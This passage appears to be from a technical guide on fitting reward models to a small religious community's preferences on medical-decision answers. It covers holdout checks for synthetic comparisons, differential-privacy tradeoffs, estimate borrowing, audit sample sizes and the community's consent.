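Suppose a developer holds back 100 human comparisons, 70 of which favour A, and rejects any large batch whose rate for A differs by more than 9 points. If the group's true rate is 70%, this rule rejects a batch that has fallen to 50% about 99% of the time, but one that has fallen to 60% only 59% of the time. Rejecting a batch costs one or two cents a comparison. The human records are the main expense, and generating more data does not reduce the number needed.

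Anchoring also copies the real sample's faults. *SynQuE* (2025), which selects synthetic datasets by their similarity to a small real sample, warns that this will reproduce any bias in the sample. If all 100 hidden comparisons came from one mosque, the check would reject a realistic answer from another mosque. Members of the group should therefore also read some of the generated answers, because a batch can have the right proportions and still consist of caricatures.

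### A worked decision: 200 comparisons

Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons, 200 of them from members of one religious community. The questions are about medical decisions, and the community's members choose A, an answer that involves an imam, in 70% of their comparisons. Other groups choose A half the time on average, with a spread of 10 percentage points between groups.

The developer should first count how many people made the comparisons. If four annotators made 50 comparisons each, user-level privacy leaves almost nothing to learn, and the only useful step is to recruit more people. Suppose instead that 200 people made one comparison each, and that they and their community have agreed to this use of the data.

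The developer sets aside 100 comparisons for testing, keeps their exact labels in secure storage, and uses the other 100 for training. The choice of privacy method then matters more than any later correction.

| Protection for the 100 training labels | Plausible range | Weight on own data | Estimate after borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% to 79% | 0.83 | 67% |
| Trusted party adds noise to the total, ε = 1 | 61% to 79% | 0.81 | 66% |
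| Randomized response, ε = 4 | 61% to 79% | 0.81 | 66% |
| Randomized response, ε = 1 | 49% to 91% | 0.47 | 59% |

If the community trusts the developer, or an independent body, to hold the real labels, adding noise once to the total is clearly best, because it gives the stronger guarantee with almost no loss of accuracy. If it trusts nobody with them, the choice is between weak protection and an estimate that can't quite rule out a majority for B. The people who made the comparisons should have a say in that choice.

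100 comparisons are too few to train a separate reward model, so the developer should use shared traits with group-specific weights and cap the group's influence. Even with that training, if someone reveals nothing about her beliefs, the model should ask who the patient wants involved instead of applying the community's 66% or the general 50%.

Two thousand generated comparisons would cost $20 to $40, and the developer could check them against the 100 it set aside. It would then need fresh human comparisons for the final audit, because it has already used the old ones to choose the data. A hundred would be enough to detect a fall in agreement from 70% to 50%. Detecting a fall to 60% would take about 350, which would cost roughly $800 to $2,600 at the rates above. Those 350 comparisons are the best use of the next few thousand dollars, ahead of a more elaborate training method whose benefit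 the developer could not measure.

If the community declines, or the developer can find nobody else, the developer should let users state their own preferences. It should not use simulated members as substitutes, and it should disclose that it has not tested the model for this group.
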